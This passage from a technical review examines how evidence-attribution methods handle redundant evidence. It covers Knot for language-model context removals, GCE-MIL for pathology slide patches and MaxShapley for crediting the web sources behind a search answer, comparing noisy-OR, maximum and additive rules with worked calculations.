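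Part of this advantage is easy to gain because average labels differ between datasets. The average label for removals was 0.711 on SQuAD and 0.654 on HotpotQA, but only 0.309 on MMLU, 0.217 on TruthfulQA and 0.208 on MedQA. A rule that always predicts 1 for the first two datasets and 0 for the other three would have an error of 1 minus the average label on each of the first two and the average label itself on each of the others. Its average error, weighted by the number of test removals, would be 0.295. That is lower than the leave-one-out error of 0.394 and close to the error of the decision trees, even though the rule ignores which units are missing.

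Knot's input does not include the dataset's name, but Knot could often infer it, since only SQuAD and HotpotQA supply their own text. Its error of 0.211 is still well below 0.295, so it has learned more than how to identify the dataset. Tong and colleagues do not break the pooled results down by dataset, so we cannot tell how much more. The rank correlations have the same problem, since a method can raise them merely by ranking SQuAD removals above MedQA removals.

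For single units, they removed each method's top-ranked units, or kept only those, and checked how the answer changed. Knot did best among the methods that make no extra calls.

They also used the rankings to look for wrong answers. They counted an answer as risky if it changes when the model loses its two top-ranked units and also fails when the model has only those two. Of the 10% of answers that looked riskiest under Knot's ranking, 70% were wrong, compared with 21% of all answers. No other method did as well on this slice, but two reached 60%, and the reported error rates suggest that the slice held only about ten questions. Over all the answers, Knot's AUROC was 0.677, below the decision trees at 0.717 and leave-one-out at 0.734. The test also requires new calls to the model, which Knot is meant to avoid.

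### Noisy-OR on the removed side

Tong and colleagues write that noisy-OR saturates when several candidates cover the same factor, and that a sum does not saturate when candidates are substitutes. They do not discuss the difference between adding evidence and removing it, so the calculations below are an independent analysis of their formulas, not results from their experiments.

As shown earlier, noisy-OR over removed units suits jointly necessary evidence but not substitutes, because its prediction for removing two units together can never exceed the sum of its predictions for removing each one alone, even when averaged over several factors.

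Knot's calibration can lift this limit. Take two substitutes that both cover a single factor with strength 0.3. The coverage is 0.3 for removing one and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for removing both. With γ = 3, the predictions are

0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.7³) = 0.07 for one, and 0.51³ / (0.51³ + 0.49³) = 0.53 for both.

Removing the pair now has a much larger predicted effect than the two single removals combined, because the calibration curve is steep in the middle and flat near 0. If γ is 1 or less, the curve is no steeper in the middle than at its ends, and the old limit still holds.

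The next table compares two calibrated fits with the noisy-OR and additive fits given earlier for two substitutes. The squared error is the total across both single removals and the joint removal.

| Rule | Remove one | Remove both | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect | 0 | 1 | |
| Noisy-OR, best fit | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Additive, best fit | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Calibrated with γ = 3, coverage 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
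| Calibrated with γ = 3, coverage 0.37 (best fit) | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

The same γ also works for jointly necessary passages. If each has a coverage of 0.8, the predictions are 0.98 for removing one and more than 0.99 for removing both. Knot could therefore represent both relations by giving substitutes moderate coverage and necessary units high coverage. Whether it does so depends on the fitted value of γ, which Tong and colleagues do not report. They credit the noisy-OR with handling redundancy and describe the calibration only as a way to map coverage onto the labels' scale.

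Even a large γ does not help when two facts each appear in two passages. Suppose the question is when the bridge opened and who designed it, two passages give the year, and two others name the architect. Removing both passages that give the year destroys the answer, but removing one of them and one that names the architect has no effect.

Now suppose Knot works as intended, with one factor for the year and one for the architect, each with weight ½, and every passage covers its own factor with strength 0.4. Removing both passages with the year gives κ = ½ × 0.64 = 0.32. Removing one passage of each kind gives κ = ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.40. With γ = 3, the predictions are 0.09 and 0.23, so Knot predicts a larger effect for removing one of each kind, even though that removal is harmless.

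Different numbers do not repair this. Let aᵣ be the coverage of factor r by each passage with the year, and cᵣ its coverage by each passage with the architect. Compare κ for removing one of each kind with the average κ of the two removals that take out both copies of a fact. The difference is

½ Σ wᵣ (aᵣ − cᵣ)²,

which is never negative. So the harmless removal always has at least as much coverage as one of the two destructive ones. The calibration preserves the order of the coverages, so no value of γ can reverse it.

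This argument assumes that copies have the same coverage, which is natural if their texts are nearly identical. It would not hold if Knot gave the two copies of a fact different factors, so that they overlapped less with each other than with passages about the other fact. But then shared factors would no longer indicate shared information, which is how Tong and colleagues interpret them.

A more direct remedy would be to apply the noisy-OR to the units that remain. The predicted effect of a removal would be F(all units) − F(remaining units), where F is the coverage function. If each of the two passages with the year fully covers that fact, removing one gives 1 − 1 = 0 and removing both gives 1 − 0 = 1. The levelling off would then come from substitutes among the remaining units. Evidence that is jointly necessary would still need a different rule.

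### What the ablation isolates

The main evidence for the noisy-OR is an ablation, a test that takes out one component at a time. Tong and colleagues replaced the latent factors with an additive formula that also has a term for pairs:

Ŝ(R) = Σ uᵢ + Σ Iᵢⱼ, cut off below 0 and above 1,

where the first sum runs over the removed units and the second over selected pairs of them. A small neural network computes each Iᵢⱼ from the vectors of the two units.

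| Version | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Knot | 0.211 | 0.699 |
| Without the ranking objective | 0.212 | 0.685 |
| Without the gate | 0.224 | 0.694 |
| Without the word features | 0.242 | 0.637 |
| Additive with pairwise terms | 0.244 | 0.604 |

The additive version is clearly worse. Tong and colleagues think this is because a sum handles redundancy poorly, but the formula they tested can handle the redundancy in all the examples above. It fits two substitutes exactly with u = 0 for each passage and I = 1 for the pair. It fits the question about the year and the architect exactly with I = 1 for each of the two pairs of copies and 0 for everything else, a pattern that Knot reverses if its factors stand for facts. For jointly necessary passages, u = 1 for each is enough, because the sum, 2, is capped at 1.

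Pairwise terms alone fail for three or more copies, but the cut-off can correct this too. Suppose there are three copies, and each removed passage contributes −⅓ and each removed pair +⅔. Removing one passage gives −⅓, which the cut-off raises to 0. Removing two gives −⅔ + ⅔ = 0, and removing all three gives −1 + 2 = 1. This solution requires negative scores for single passages, and it is unclear from the description of the ablation whether these are allowed.

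Since the additive version can express saturation and substitution, its worse results must have another cause. It may have been harder to train. A question with 12 units has 66 possible pairs, but the training data contain only about eight labeled removals per question. Also, when a sum falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the cut-off leaves the training procedure with no indication of which way to adjust it. The additive version also lacks the calibration with γ, so the comparison changes at least the factors, the noisy-OR and the calibration at once.

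Another test by Tong and colleagues makes it less likely that separate factors for separate facts explain the gain. The average error was slightly lower with 2 latent factors than with 30. They chose 30 because it did better on the correlations and on an error measure that penalizes large mistakes more. Two factors can hardly separate the facts behind a varied pool of about 11 units, so much of Knot's accuracy must come from elsewhere. Removing the word features raised the error almost as much as removing the factors.

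Noisy-OR could also fit these datasets for a reason unrelated to redundancy. In SQuAD, one sentence of the supplied text often contains the answer. Removing that sentence, alone or with others, then has the full effect, and a noisy-OR describes this exactly by giving the sentence a coverage near 1. HotpotQA questions tend to need two facts, and removing either one loses the answer. These two datasets supply 53% of the test removals.

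Testing two more versions would help separate the explanations. One would keep the factors and the calibration but replace the noisy-OR with a capped sum. The other would give the additive formula the same calibration. If both came close to 0.211, the noisy-OR would contribute little to that result.

A test on known copies would be even more convincing. An experimenter could add a paraphrase of a decisive passage, then remove the original alone, the paraphrase alone, and both together, and compare the three effects with Knot's predictions. Tong and colleagues report no such test, and they lightly de-duplicated the pool of units before the experiments, so the clearest copies were probably missing.

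Natural copies would also work if someone could find them. Yuan and colleagues built a detector in which a vision-language model states the fact in a given region and checks whether other regions establish it. Measured against their annotations, half of the pages the detector accepted contained a copy, and it found 47% of the pages with copies. These figures rose to 68% and 55% after a reviewer found copies that the annotations had missed. Matching key numbers and phrases without this check found 88% of the pages, but only a quarter of the matches were copies, because a value such as "41%" recurs with unrelated meanings.

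The detector missed some copies but still revealed most of the redundancy in the masking experiments. Masking the annotated evidence plus the copies the detector found closed 78% of the gap between masking the annotated evidence alone and also masking every known copy. The same procedure could select test cases for Knot.

### Removals without an effect

Knot's training data also include too few of the removals that would teach it about copies. The sign that two pieces of evidence are substitutes is that removing either one alone has no effect. But Tong and colleagues filtered the removals to keep informative ones, along with a controlled number that had no effect. The table shows the outcome for five of their seven main ways of choosing what to remove from the training questions.

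| Units removed | Removals tried | Share kept | Average label of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 5,107 | 22% | 0.39 |
| Large random subset | 5,032 | 57% | 0.40 |
| Most relevant units | 5,013 | 71% | 0.64 |
| Mixture of sources | 4,915 | 50% | 0.72 |
| Background units, as a control | 4,188 | 27% | 0.04 |

If all the discarded random pairs had no effect, the average label for random pairs would have been 0.09 before the filter, less than a quarter of the value after it. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since some of the discarded pairs came from questions the model had answered incorrectly from the start.

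Dropping zeros makes substitutes easier to misread. In the bridge example, the full record is 0, 0 and 1. If the filter discards both zeros, only the label of 1 for the joint removal remains, and a noisy-OR can fit it by giving either passage a coverage of 1. It would then predict that removing that passage alone destroys the answer. The rank head's hint for each passage also rises from ½ to 1.

The test set was filtered in a similar way, so the error of 0.211 was measured on removals that have an effect unusually often. Ordinary removals from a redundant set of search results will have no effect far more often, and the experiments do not show how well Knot predicts those cases.

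Benchmarks built by deleting evidence can lose redundant cases in a similar way. DocAttriBench tests whether models can point to the evidence for an answer in a document. Its builders masked each element of a page, chose the one whose removal made the answer least predictable, and filtered out ambiguous cases. Of the questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, the benchmark kept 78 of the 115 whose fact appeared only once (68%), but 11 of the 30 whose fact had a copy (37%). Yuan and colleagues present this as an association because they did not have the builders' filtering records.

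The labels for MMLU raise a separate problem. Each label is a weighted sum of the loss of correctness and the change in the answer, so the average label should equal the same weighted sum of their averages. It does for four of the datasets, to within rounding. For the MMLU test questions, the two parts average 0.141 and 0.100, which would give an average label of 0.116, but the reported average is 0.309. The training and development sets show similar gaps, and Tong and colleagues do not explain them. MMLU supplies 29% of the test removals, so an error in its labels would affect the overall results.

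### Answering with no units at all

The model's own knowledge can substitute for any of the units, as the fine-tuning experiments of Trinh and colleagues showed. To check for this, Tong and colleagues asked the model each question without any units. It was correct on 0.8% of the MMLU questions, 1.7% of the MedQA questions and 8.6% of the TruthfulQA questions. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the model could answer almost none of the questions from its own knowledge.

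That cannot be right for MMLU, because the prompt still listed the answer options, and guessing among four of them would be correct 25% of the time. Qwen, the model's developer, reports a score of 93.3% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions, although its testing conditions may have differed. The figure is low because the scoring counts an abstention or an unsupported answer as wrong. Tong and colleagues describe the condition as a check on whether the model relies on the supplied evidence, not as a baseline for guessing, but it cannot distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it but does not use it.

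The pool of units supports the same conclusion. Only 39% of the 500 MMLU test questions had a unit that contained the text of the correct answer. With the full pool, the model still answered at least 433 questions correctly, including at least 238 for which no unit contained that text. Some units may have supported the answer in other words, but for many questions the model probably relied on what it already knew.

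The same scoring may have affected the labels. A correct answer cannot become wrong without changing, yet removals made a correct answer wrong more often than they changed the answer, by about 4 percentage points on the MMLU test questions and about 6 on MedQA and TruthfulQA. Abstentions would produce this gap if the scorer marked them as wrong but did not count them as a change of option. Some labels would then mark a removal as making the answer wrong when the model had abstained for lack of support and could still have answered correctly.

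If the model answers from memory whenever any text is present but abstains when there is none, every unit can substitute for every other, even if it is irrelevant. On MMLU, the model kept its correct answer in 86% of the removals in the test set, but answered correctly in under 1% of cases with no units. This pattern would be hard to fit with a noisy-OR over removed units, because almost all of the effect appears only when the last unit is removed.

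## GCE-MIL: choosing tissue patches that support a diagnosis

GCE-MIL, a May 2026 method for explaining diagnoses based on tissue slides, applies noisy-OR to the evidence that remains, whereas Knot applies it to the evidence that someone removes. The units of evidence are small patches, because a scanned slide is so large that software cuts it into hundreds or thousands of them. Hospitals usually record one diagnosis per slide without marking which patches show the disease. Multiple instance learning (MIL) trains a model on such data by treating each slide as a bag of patches with a single label.

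In the standard design, an encoder turns each patch i into a vector hᵢ, and a small network gives it a score zᵢ. The model then computes

αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ) and h = Σ αᵢhᵢ

and predicts the diagnosis from the weighted average h. The attention weights αᵢ sum to 1. Researchers often color the slide by these weights and present the result as the evidence. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) does this for a lung cancer slide and notes how well the colored area overlaps with a pathologist's outline of the tumor. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020) had already cautioned that such scores are only relative.

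### Several sets of patches, each enough

Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, looked for redundancy in BRACS, a collection of 525 breast-tissue slides in seven diagnostic categories. They searched each slide for a small set of patches that was sufficient for a standard attention model, meaning that the model, given only those patches, still predicted the same class with a probability at most 0.05 lower. They then set these patches aside and searched the rest of the slide for another sufficient set.

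| Patches per set | Slides with at least two separate sets | Slides with at least three | Average sets per slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72.67% | 50.35% | 2.23 |
| 16 | 51.07% | 21.88% | 1.73 |
| 32 | 29.00% | 7.83% | 1.37 |

With eight patches per set, nearly three quarters of the validation slides had at least two sufficient sets with no patch in common. The average of 2.23 sets per slide probably understates the redundancy, because the search seems to have stopped at three sets. In each row, the average equals 1 plus the shares of slides with at least two and at least three sets, so no slide was counted as having a fourth. The counts fall as the sets grow, perhaps because one set of 32 patches can contain several sufficient sets of eight.

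The attention formula helps explain why so few patches can be enough. Suppose a slide has 10 tumor patches, each with exp(z) = 9, and 90 normal patches, each with exp(z) = 1. The tumor patches have half the total weight. If the input is just one tumor patch, that patch has all the weight, so the average h includes no normal patches. A small set of tumor patches can therefore give the classifier a clearer signal than the whole slide.

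A single ranking cannot show this redundancy. Suppose the four patches with the most attention are A, B, C and D. The ranking would be the same whether the prediction needs all four or holds with either pair, A and B or C and D. The ranking does help to find sufficient sets, although it does not show which patches belong to which set. When Li and Su took the eight patches with the most attention in each round, they found at least two sets on 70.89% of slides, compared with 0.38% for random patches.

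### From concepts to a set of patches

GCE-MIL adds a patch selector to an existing model, which Li and Su call the backbone. It starts from eight short descriptions of tissue features, chosen before training. For breast tissue, these include "gland formation", "mitotic activity" and "necrosis". TITAN, a model trained on pathology images and text, turns each description into a fixed vector aₘ.

A trainable layer maps each patch into the same space, where GCE-MIL computes its response to each concept:

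rᵢₘ = σ(8 · (cosine similarity of patch i and concept m − 0.15)),

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. A similarity of 0.5 gives a response of 0.94.

A small network also gives every patch a gate πᵢ between 0 and 1, based on its appearance and position. Training pushes the gates towards 0 or 1 and penalizes an average gate above 0.05, so the selector keeps about 5% of the patches. In attention models, the gate multiplies a patch's weight before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. In some other backbones, it multiplies the patch's vector.

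The coverage of concept m is a noisy-OR over the selected patches, and the total coverage for a diagnosis c is a weighted sum:

vₘ = 1 − ∏ (1 − πᵢrᵢₘ) and U = Σ wₘvₘ, with weights wₘ ≥ 0 that depend on c.

The diagnosis still comes from the backbone, not from the coverage. Coverage influences the gates during training and helps choose the final set of patches. To choose this set, GCE-MIL first keeps every patch with a gate above 0.5. If any concept's coverage is below 0.95, it adds the patch that raises U the most, and repeats this until all eight concepts reach 0.95. Li and Su call this step greedy repair.

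### What the greedy guarantee covers

Like the earlier coverage models, U has diminishing returns. Adding patch i to a set S raises the coverage of concept m by rᵢₘ ∏ (1 − rⱼₘ), where the product is over the patches j in S. Enlarging S only adds factors of at most 1 to this product, so it can't increase the gain from adding patch i.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value for such functions. Let U* be the highest coverage that any k patches can reach. At any step, adding all k patches of the best set would raise the coverage to at least U*. Because returns diminish, the separate gains of those patches sum to at least the remaining gap, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice has the largest gain, so it closes at least as much. After k steps, the gap is therefore at most (1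 − 1/k)ᵏU*, which is less than U*/e.

This guarantee assumes a fixed number of patches, but GCE-MIL's repair stops when it reaches a coverage target. Li and Su therefore claim the guarantee only for repair restricted to a fixed-size shortlist. They also state that it applies to the coverage score, not to whether the chosen patches preserve the classifier's prediction.

The GCE-MIL paper proves a limit on how far the prediction can change when patches are omitted, which depends on the concepts that the remaining patches leave uncovered. The proof assumes that the concepts capture everything relevant in the omitted patches and that each remaining patch keeps its weight when others are removed. Standard attention breaks the second assumption because the weights of the remaining patches rise to sum to 1.

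*EvLink* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theorem to choose passages for question answering. A language model splits the question into one to four needs, and an embedding model scores how well each of 100 candidate passages supports each need. EvLink then picks five passages greedily, each time adding the one that most increases the total noisy-OR coverage of the needs. The guarantee applies directly because the number of passages is fixed. For five passages it is slightly stronger, at 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

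One test question is about the nationality of Beatrice I, Countess of Burgundy's husband. The initial search returned pages about several other women named Beatrice, and the coverage step replaced one of those pages with the page about Beatrice I's husband, Frederick I. The answer requires both Beatrice I's page and Frederick I's, so a noisy-OR over the final answer would give each page 0, but EvLink credits each for the need it meets. This makes coverage useful for choosing passages, although it no longer describes the probability of a correct answer.

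Without the coverage step, the share of questions with every needed passage among the five fell from 93.3% to 90.5% on HotpotQA, from 89.5% to 82.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 45.3% to 42.2% on MuSiQue. Zheng and colleagues compared coverage only with the order in which the search found the passages, so the test does not show whether noisy-OR does better than a maximum or a capped sum. Noisy-OR may behave much like a maximum here because the scores are rescaled so that the best candidate gets 1. If EvLink rescales separately for each need, choosing that candidate covers the need completely, and a second, corroborating passage adds nothing.

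### Results on nine datasets

Li and Su added GCE-MIL to nine backbones and tested each on nine datasets, four for diagnosis and five for patient survival. They first measured how the score changed when a model was given only the selected patches, and when it was given only the others. The table gives averages over all nine datasets.

| Patches selected | Change when only these remain | Change when these are removed |
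|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Highest gradient saliency | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| By GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

The first column tests sufficiency and the second tests necessity. GCE-MIL did much better than attention on both. Predictions also improved. On the diagnostic datasets, Macro-F1, an accuracy score that counts every class equally, rose by an average of 0.024 over the 36 combinations of backbone and dataset. The average gain was 0.046 on BRACS but about 0.01 on the lung and prostate datasets. Twenty-two of the 36 gains were statistically significant at the 5% level. On the survival datasets, the C-index, which measures how well a model orders patients by risk, rose by an average of 0.014.

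Pathologists' outlines of tumors provide an independent check on the evidence map. On the CAMELYON-16 dataset, GCE-MIL raised the overlap between the map and the outlined tumor from 0.42 to 0.55 for the standard attention model, on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the evidence lies in the right tissue. But the overlap is highest when the map marks the whole tumor, including patches that the model doesn't need.

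Some of the published numbers conflict. Li and Su define "evidence sufficiency" as the score on the selected patches alone, which is also what the keep-only test measures. One table lists 0.722 for the keep-only score and 0.533 for evidence sufficiency, both averaged over the nine datasets. The full-slide score is 0.718, so using only the selected patches either doesn't reduce the score or reduces it by 0.185. GCE-MIL beats attention on both measures, but only the keep-only score supports the claim that its patches are sufficient.

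It is also unclear which encoder produced the main BRACS gains. Li and Su say that their main results use UNI, a large pathology encoder. But for the four backbones they also tested with other encoders, the main BRACS scores match those listed for a smaller encoder. The average gain listed is 0.049 for the smaller encoder and 0.029 for UNI.

### Whether noisy-OR is responsible

Li and Su did not test GCE-MIL with mean or attention pooling in place of noisy-OR. They object that mean pooling cannot distinguish many weak responses from one strong response, and that attention makes concepts compete.

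Noisy-OR has the first problem too. A patch with a cosine similarity of 0 to a concept still gets a response of 0.23, so twelve such patches have a coverage of 1 − 0.77¹² = 0.96, above the target of 0.95. A slide could therefore reach the target for necrosis without containing any. The repair rule requires every slide to cover all eight concepts, including those it doesn't show. On a slide with 2,000 patches, the selector keeps about 100. If these are equally similar to a concept, they miss the target only when the similarity is below about −0.29. Unless training pushes the similarity of unrelated patches that low, the repair step will rarely add anything.

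The closest experiment changed only the concepts. With random vectors in place of concepts, the drop after removing the selected patches was 0.115, about the same as the 0.120 without any concepts. The drop was 0.210 with general pathology descriptions, 0.290 with disease-specific ones and 0.412 with the full version. The content of the concepts clearly matters, and noisy-OR over meaningless concepts seems to add nothing. Whether meaningful concepts need noisy-OR remains untested.

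The formula may also fit poorly because noisy-OR treats patches as independent sources, but neighboring patches often show parts of the same gland, with the same staining and the same scanning errors. If a fold in the tissue looks slightly like necrosis in six adjacent patches, each with a response of 0.5, the coverage of necrosis is 1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.98. Li and Su list evidence near such artifacts among the most common failures in their examples.

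Noisy-OR can also level off too early. Li and Su note that the prognosis of endometrial cancer depends on the ratio of glandular to solid tissue. A slide with 10% solid tissue and one with 90% can each have full coverage of both concepts, so coverage does not distinguish them. *SCALE* (2026) notes more broadly that such features can extend over large regions or the whole slide, so showing their location often explains little.

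Scoring instances separately also works less well when the label depends on a combination of them. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) tested models on bags of handwritten digits that count as positive if they contain two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 2 matters only alongside a 1 or a 3. A model that sums a separate score for each digit had an AUROC of 0.81, while one that compares the digits with each other had 0.95. A noisy-OR over single digits would have the same difficulty as the sum.

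### Necessity against redundancy

Li and Su want the selected patches to be both sufficient and necessary, but redundancy makes this difficult. Let A and B be two sets with no patch in common, each of which alone keeps the model's probability within 0.05 of its value for the whole slide. Removing A leaves B and the rest of the tissue. If the rest doesn't lower the probability below its value for B alone, removing A lowers the probability by at most 0.05, so A is sufficient but hardly necessary.

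Normal tissue can dilute the signal in an attention model, so the drop may be larger. In the BRACS search, the drop averaged 0.08 after Li and Su removed the first set of eight patches. They acknowledge that one of several redundant regions can be sufficient without being necessary. In their review of failures, low necessity was more common than low sufficiency on most datasets.

One way to make the selection necessary is to include every copy of the evidence. GCE-MIL has room for this, since 5% of a 2,000-patch slide is 100 patches, or twelve sets of eight. But with noisy-OR, one copy can be enough to meet the coverage target. If two patches each show necrosis with a response of 0.95, the first meets the target, so the repair step does not need to add the second. Removing the first then has little effect on the diagnosis, because the second remains.

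Li and Su argue that diminishing returns help necessity by favouring patches that show different features. But this leaves out patches that repeat those features, and they can still support the diagnosis when the selected patches are removed. Diminishing returns therefore suit finding a short list of patches that is sufficient for the diagnosis, rather than a list that is necessary for it, which must also include the repeats.

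### The model that the patches explain

Another way to make the selection necessary is to change the model. *ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026) does this explicitly, by penalizing the model during training if the patches outside the selection still support the correct diagnosis. On lung cancer slides, about 8 of 6,000 patches were enough for 90% confidence, and the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of almost 0 when it used only the other patches. Without the penalty, the selector kept nearly every patch, and the probability from the downweighted remainder was 0.41. The slides contained the same tissue in both cases, so the low probability does not show that the unselected patches lacked diagnostic information.

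GCE-MIL has no such penalty, but it trains the selector and the backbone together. The gates reduce the influence of most patches during training, so the backbone may learn to rely on the others. On BRACS, limiting the average gate produced the largest gain in necessity, raising the drop after removal from 0.090 to 0.318. If the gates stay active during the removal test, they may also suppress useful evidence in the remaining patches.

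The selected patches may therefore explain the new model faithfully without explaining the original backbone. On BRACS, adding GCE-MIL raised the standard attention model's Macro-F1 from 0.634 to 0.703, so at least some of its diagnoses changed. Li and Su report average scores, which do not show how often the two models agree on individual slides.

The choice of prediction to explain can affect which method looks better, even when the model stays the same. In *CHARTER*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied methods that first reduce a slide to a shortlist of up to 1,024 patches and then choose 32 of them. They compared the model's prediction from the same 32 patches with its prediction from the whole slide and with its prediction from the shortlist. In 4 of 15 comparisons between two ways of making the shortlist, switching between the whole-slide and shortlist predictions reversed the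 winner. Two kept the same winner, and the other nine had no clear winner for at least one of those predictions.

A direct test of GCE-MIL would compare the predictions from its selected patches with the original backbone's predictions on the full slides. Li and Su ran their search for separate sufficient sets on a standard attention model. Repeating the search on the model trained with GCE-MIL would show whether the redundancy remains.

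## MaxShapley: dividing credit among sources that say the same thing

The choice between noisy-OR and the maximum affects people's income when payment depends on credit. A generative search engine retrieves web pages, and a language model uses them to write an answer for the user. Many publishers earn advertising revenue from visitors, but users who read the answer may never visit their pages. *MaxShapley* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company that, as of early 2025, about 80% of search users stopped at an AI summary at least 40% of the time. Several publishers have sued. Some services let publishers charge AI companies each time a crawler fetches a page, but that fee may not reflect how much the page contributes to an answer.

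In December 2025, Patel, Zhou and Fanti proposed MaxShapley, a way to divide the credit for a single answer among the pages that support it. A search company could split a fixed budget in proportion to the scores, or use them to decide whose advertisements appear beside the answer. Exact Shapley values would serve the same purpose, but they take a lot of computation. With six pages, a direct calculation requires one model to write an answer from each of the 64 subsets and a second model to grade each answer.

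### Key points and support

MaxShapley generates the answer only once, from all the pages. A language model then splits the reasoning behind the answer into key points, each a single fact, and removes duplicates. One question in the paper is which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The key points are that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States.

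Next, the model grades how well each page supports each key point, from 0 to 1. A grade of 0.3 means that the page has some relevant information but lacks key details, 0.7 means that it has most of the information, and 1 means that it has all of it. The value of a set of pages S is

U(S) = Σ wⱼ · max vᵢⱼ,

where vᵢⱼ is the grade of page i for point j, the maximum is over the pages in S, and the sum is over the key points. The weights wⱼ are equal in the experiments. Pages that support the same point compete with each other, while pages that support different points add to each other's value. If one page fully supports the point about the film and another fully supports the point about the government post, each gets ½.

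The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values of its terms, so MaxShapley can handle each key point separately. Suppose three pages have grades of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for the same point. The algorithm sorts the grades, then divides the first 0.2 equally among all three pages, divides the next 0.4 equally between the two with higher grades, and gives the last 0.3 to the page with the highest grade.

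| Part of the scale | Pages that reach it | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 / 3 = 0.067 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |

The weakest page gets 0.067, the middle one 0.067 + 0.2 = 0.267, and the strongest 0.267 + 0.3 = 0.567. The scores sum to 0.9, the best grade. They are exact Shapley values because, when the pages arrive in random order, only the first page to reach a stretch adds it to the total, and all the pages that reach it are equally likely to be first.

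Once the grades are known, this step needs no more calls to a language model. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, had already used sorting on the same set function for a problem where each customer uses the best of several open facilities. With 20 facilities, sorting took 0.011 seconds, compared with 558 seconds for going through every subset.

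### Agreement with human labels and full Shapley values

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts, and on MS MARCO, whose passages are less tidy. For MS MARCO, they used questions with relevance judgments from the TREC 2019 evaluation. They relabeled 100 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and 95 from MS MARCO, with six candidate sources per question. Two annotators marked the relevant sources and settled disagreements by discussion.

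For a question with K relevant sources, the main measure is the Jaccard index between those sources and the method's K top-ranked sources. If two of six sources are relevant, a method scores 1 for finding both and ⅓ for finding only one. A random ranking would average 0.24.

In the main tests on the relabeled questions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the language model, MaxShapley and full Shapley values agreed about equally well with the human labels, but the full calculation used at least 12 times as many tokens. MaxShapley was slightly ahead on HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Its ranking correlated strongly with the full Shapley ranking on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and moderately on MS MARCO. In one comparison on MuSiQue, MaxShapley scored 0.76 and the full Shapley calculation scored 0.83, with MaxShapley using 6.2% as many tokens. KernelSHAP scored 0.75 and used eight times as many tokens as MaxShapley.

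The savings are clear, but we can learn little from these two measures about how to divide credit among redundant sources, because both depend only on the order of the scores. When an answer has a single key point, the maximum, noisy-OR and a plain sum of the grades all rank the sources in the same order, so they would score the same on both measures. The baselines include neither noisy-OR nor the plain sum.

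Splitting an answer into key points can also bring back double counting. If the list for the bridge answer contains the opening year twice and the architect once, each entry has a weight of ⅓, so the sources for the year share ⅔ of the credit instead of ½. Taking the maximum prevents double credit when two pages support the same key point, but not when the same fact is listed as two key points.

Patel and colleagues tested the step that removes repeated points by leaving it out, using 30 questions per dataset. The Jaccard index fell from 0.83 to 0.81 on HotpotQA and from 0.78 to 0.73 on MS MARCO, but rose from 0.76 to 0.89 on MuSiQue. The step may sometimes remove points that are needed.

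### What a second source is worth

As shown earlier, two independent sources graded 0.6 have a combined value of 0.6 under the maximum and 0.84 under noisy-OR. If the budget is fixed and they are the only sources for an answer with a single fact, each gets half under either rule. The choice of rule affects payment when the answer contains other facts. Suppose two pages give the bridge's opening year, a third names the architect, both facts have equal weight, and every grade is 0.6.

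| Rule | Share of each page with the year | Share of the page with the architect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 25% | 50% |
| Noisy-OR | 29% | 42% |
| Sum of the grades | 33% | 33% |

Paying for corroboration therefore leaves less money for the only page that names the architect. The Shapley values of a noisy-OR are also quick to compute, so speed is not a reason to prefer the maximum here.

A better reason for caution is that the grades are not probabilities. Two pages that lack the same key detail might each get 0.3, and noisy-OR would give the pair 0.51 even though the detail is still missing. If instead each page supplies the detail the other lacks, together they might fully support the point, and both rules would score them too low.

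The paper's appendix offers another way to reward corroboration, using "coverage games" in which each source covers a region of an abstract space. If t of the chosen sources cover a point, the point contributes g(t) times its value. The Shapley value divides this contribution equally among the sources that cover the point. They are equally likely to arrive in any order, and the amounts they add, from g(1) − g(0) to g(t) − g(t − 1), sum to g(t) because g(0) = 0.

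The maximum is a simple case. A page with a grade of 0.6 covers the line from 0 to 0.6, and g is 1 wherever at least one page reaches. To reward further support, Patel and colleagues suggest

g(t) = 1 + λ(t − 1) for t ≥ 1,

with λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 gives the maximum, and setting it to 1 gives the plain sum. With λ = 0.4, two pages at 0.6 are worth 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84, the same as under noisy-OR. But three are worth 1.08, where noisy-OR gives 0.936, because this curve never levels off. The appendix therefore also suggests putting a cap on g.

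Noisy-OR fits the same framework if the regions change instead of the curve. If one source covers the left 60% of a square with an area of 1 and another covers the bottom 60%, together they cover 0.84, with an overlap of 0.36. Each gets the 0.24 that it alone covers plus half the overlap, for a total of 0.42. Two copies of the same source would both cover the left 60%, so they would be worth 0.6 together. How much a second source adds to the total credit therefore depends on how much of its region lies outside the first one's.

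This often can't be determined from the text alone, so Patel and colleagues recommend removing duplicates, grouping related sources or limiting the reward before paying for corroboration.

### Posting a second copy

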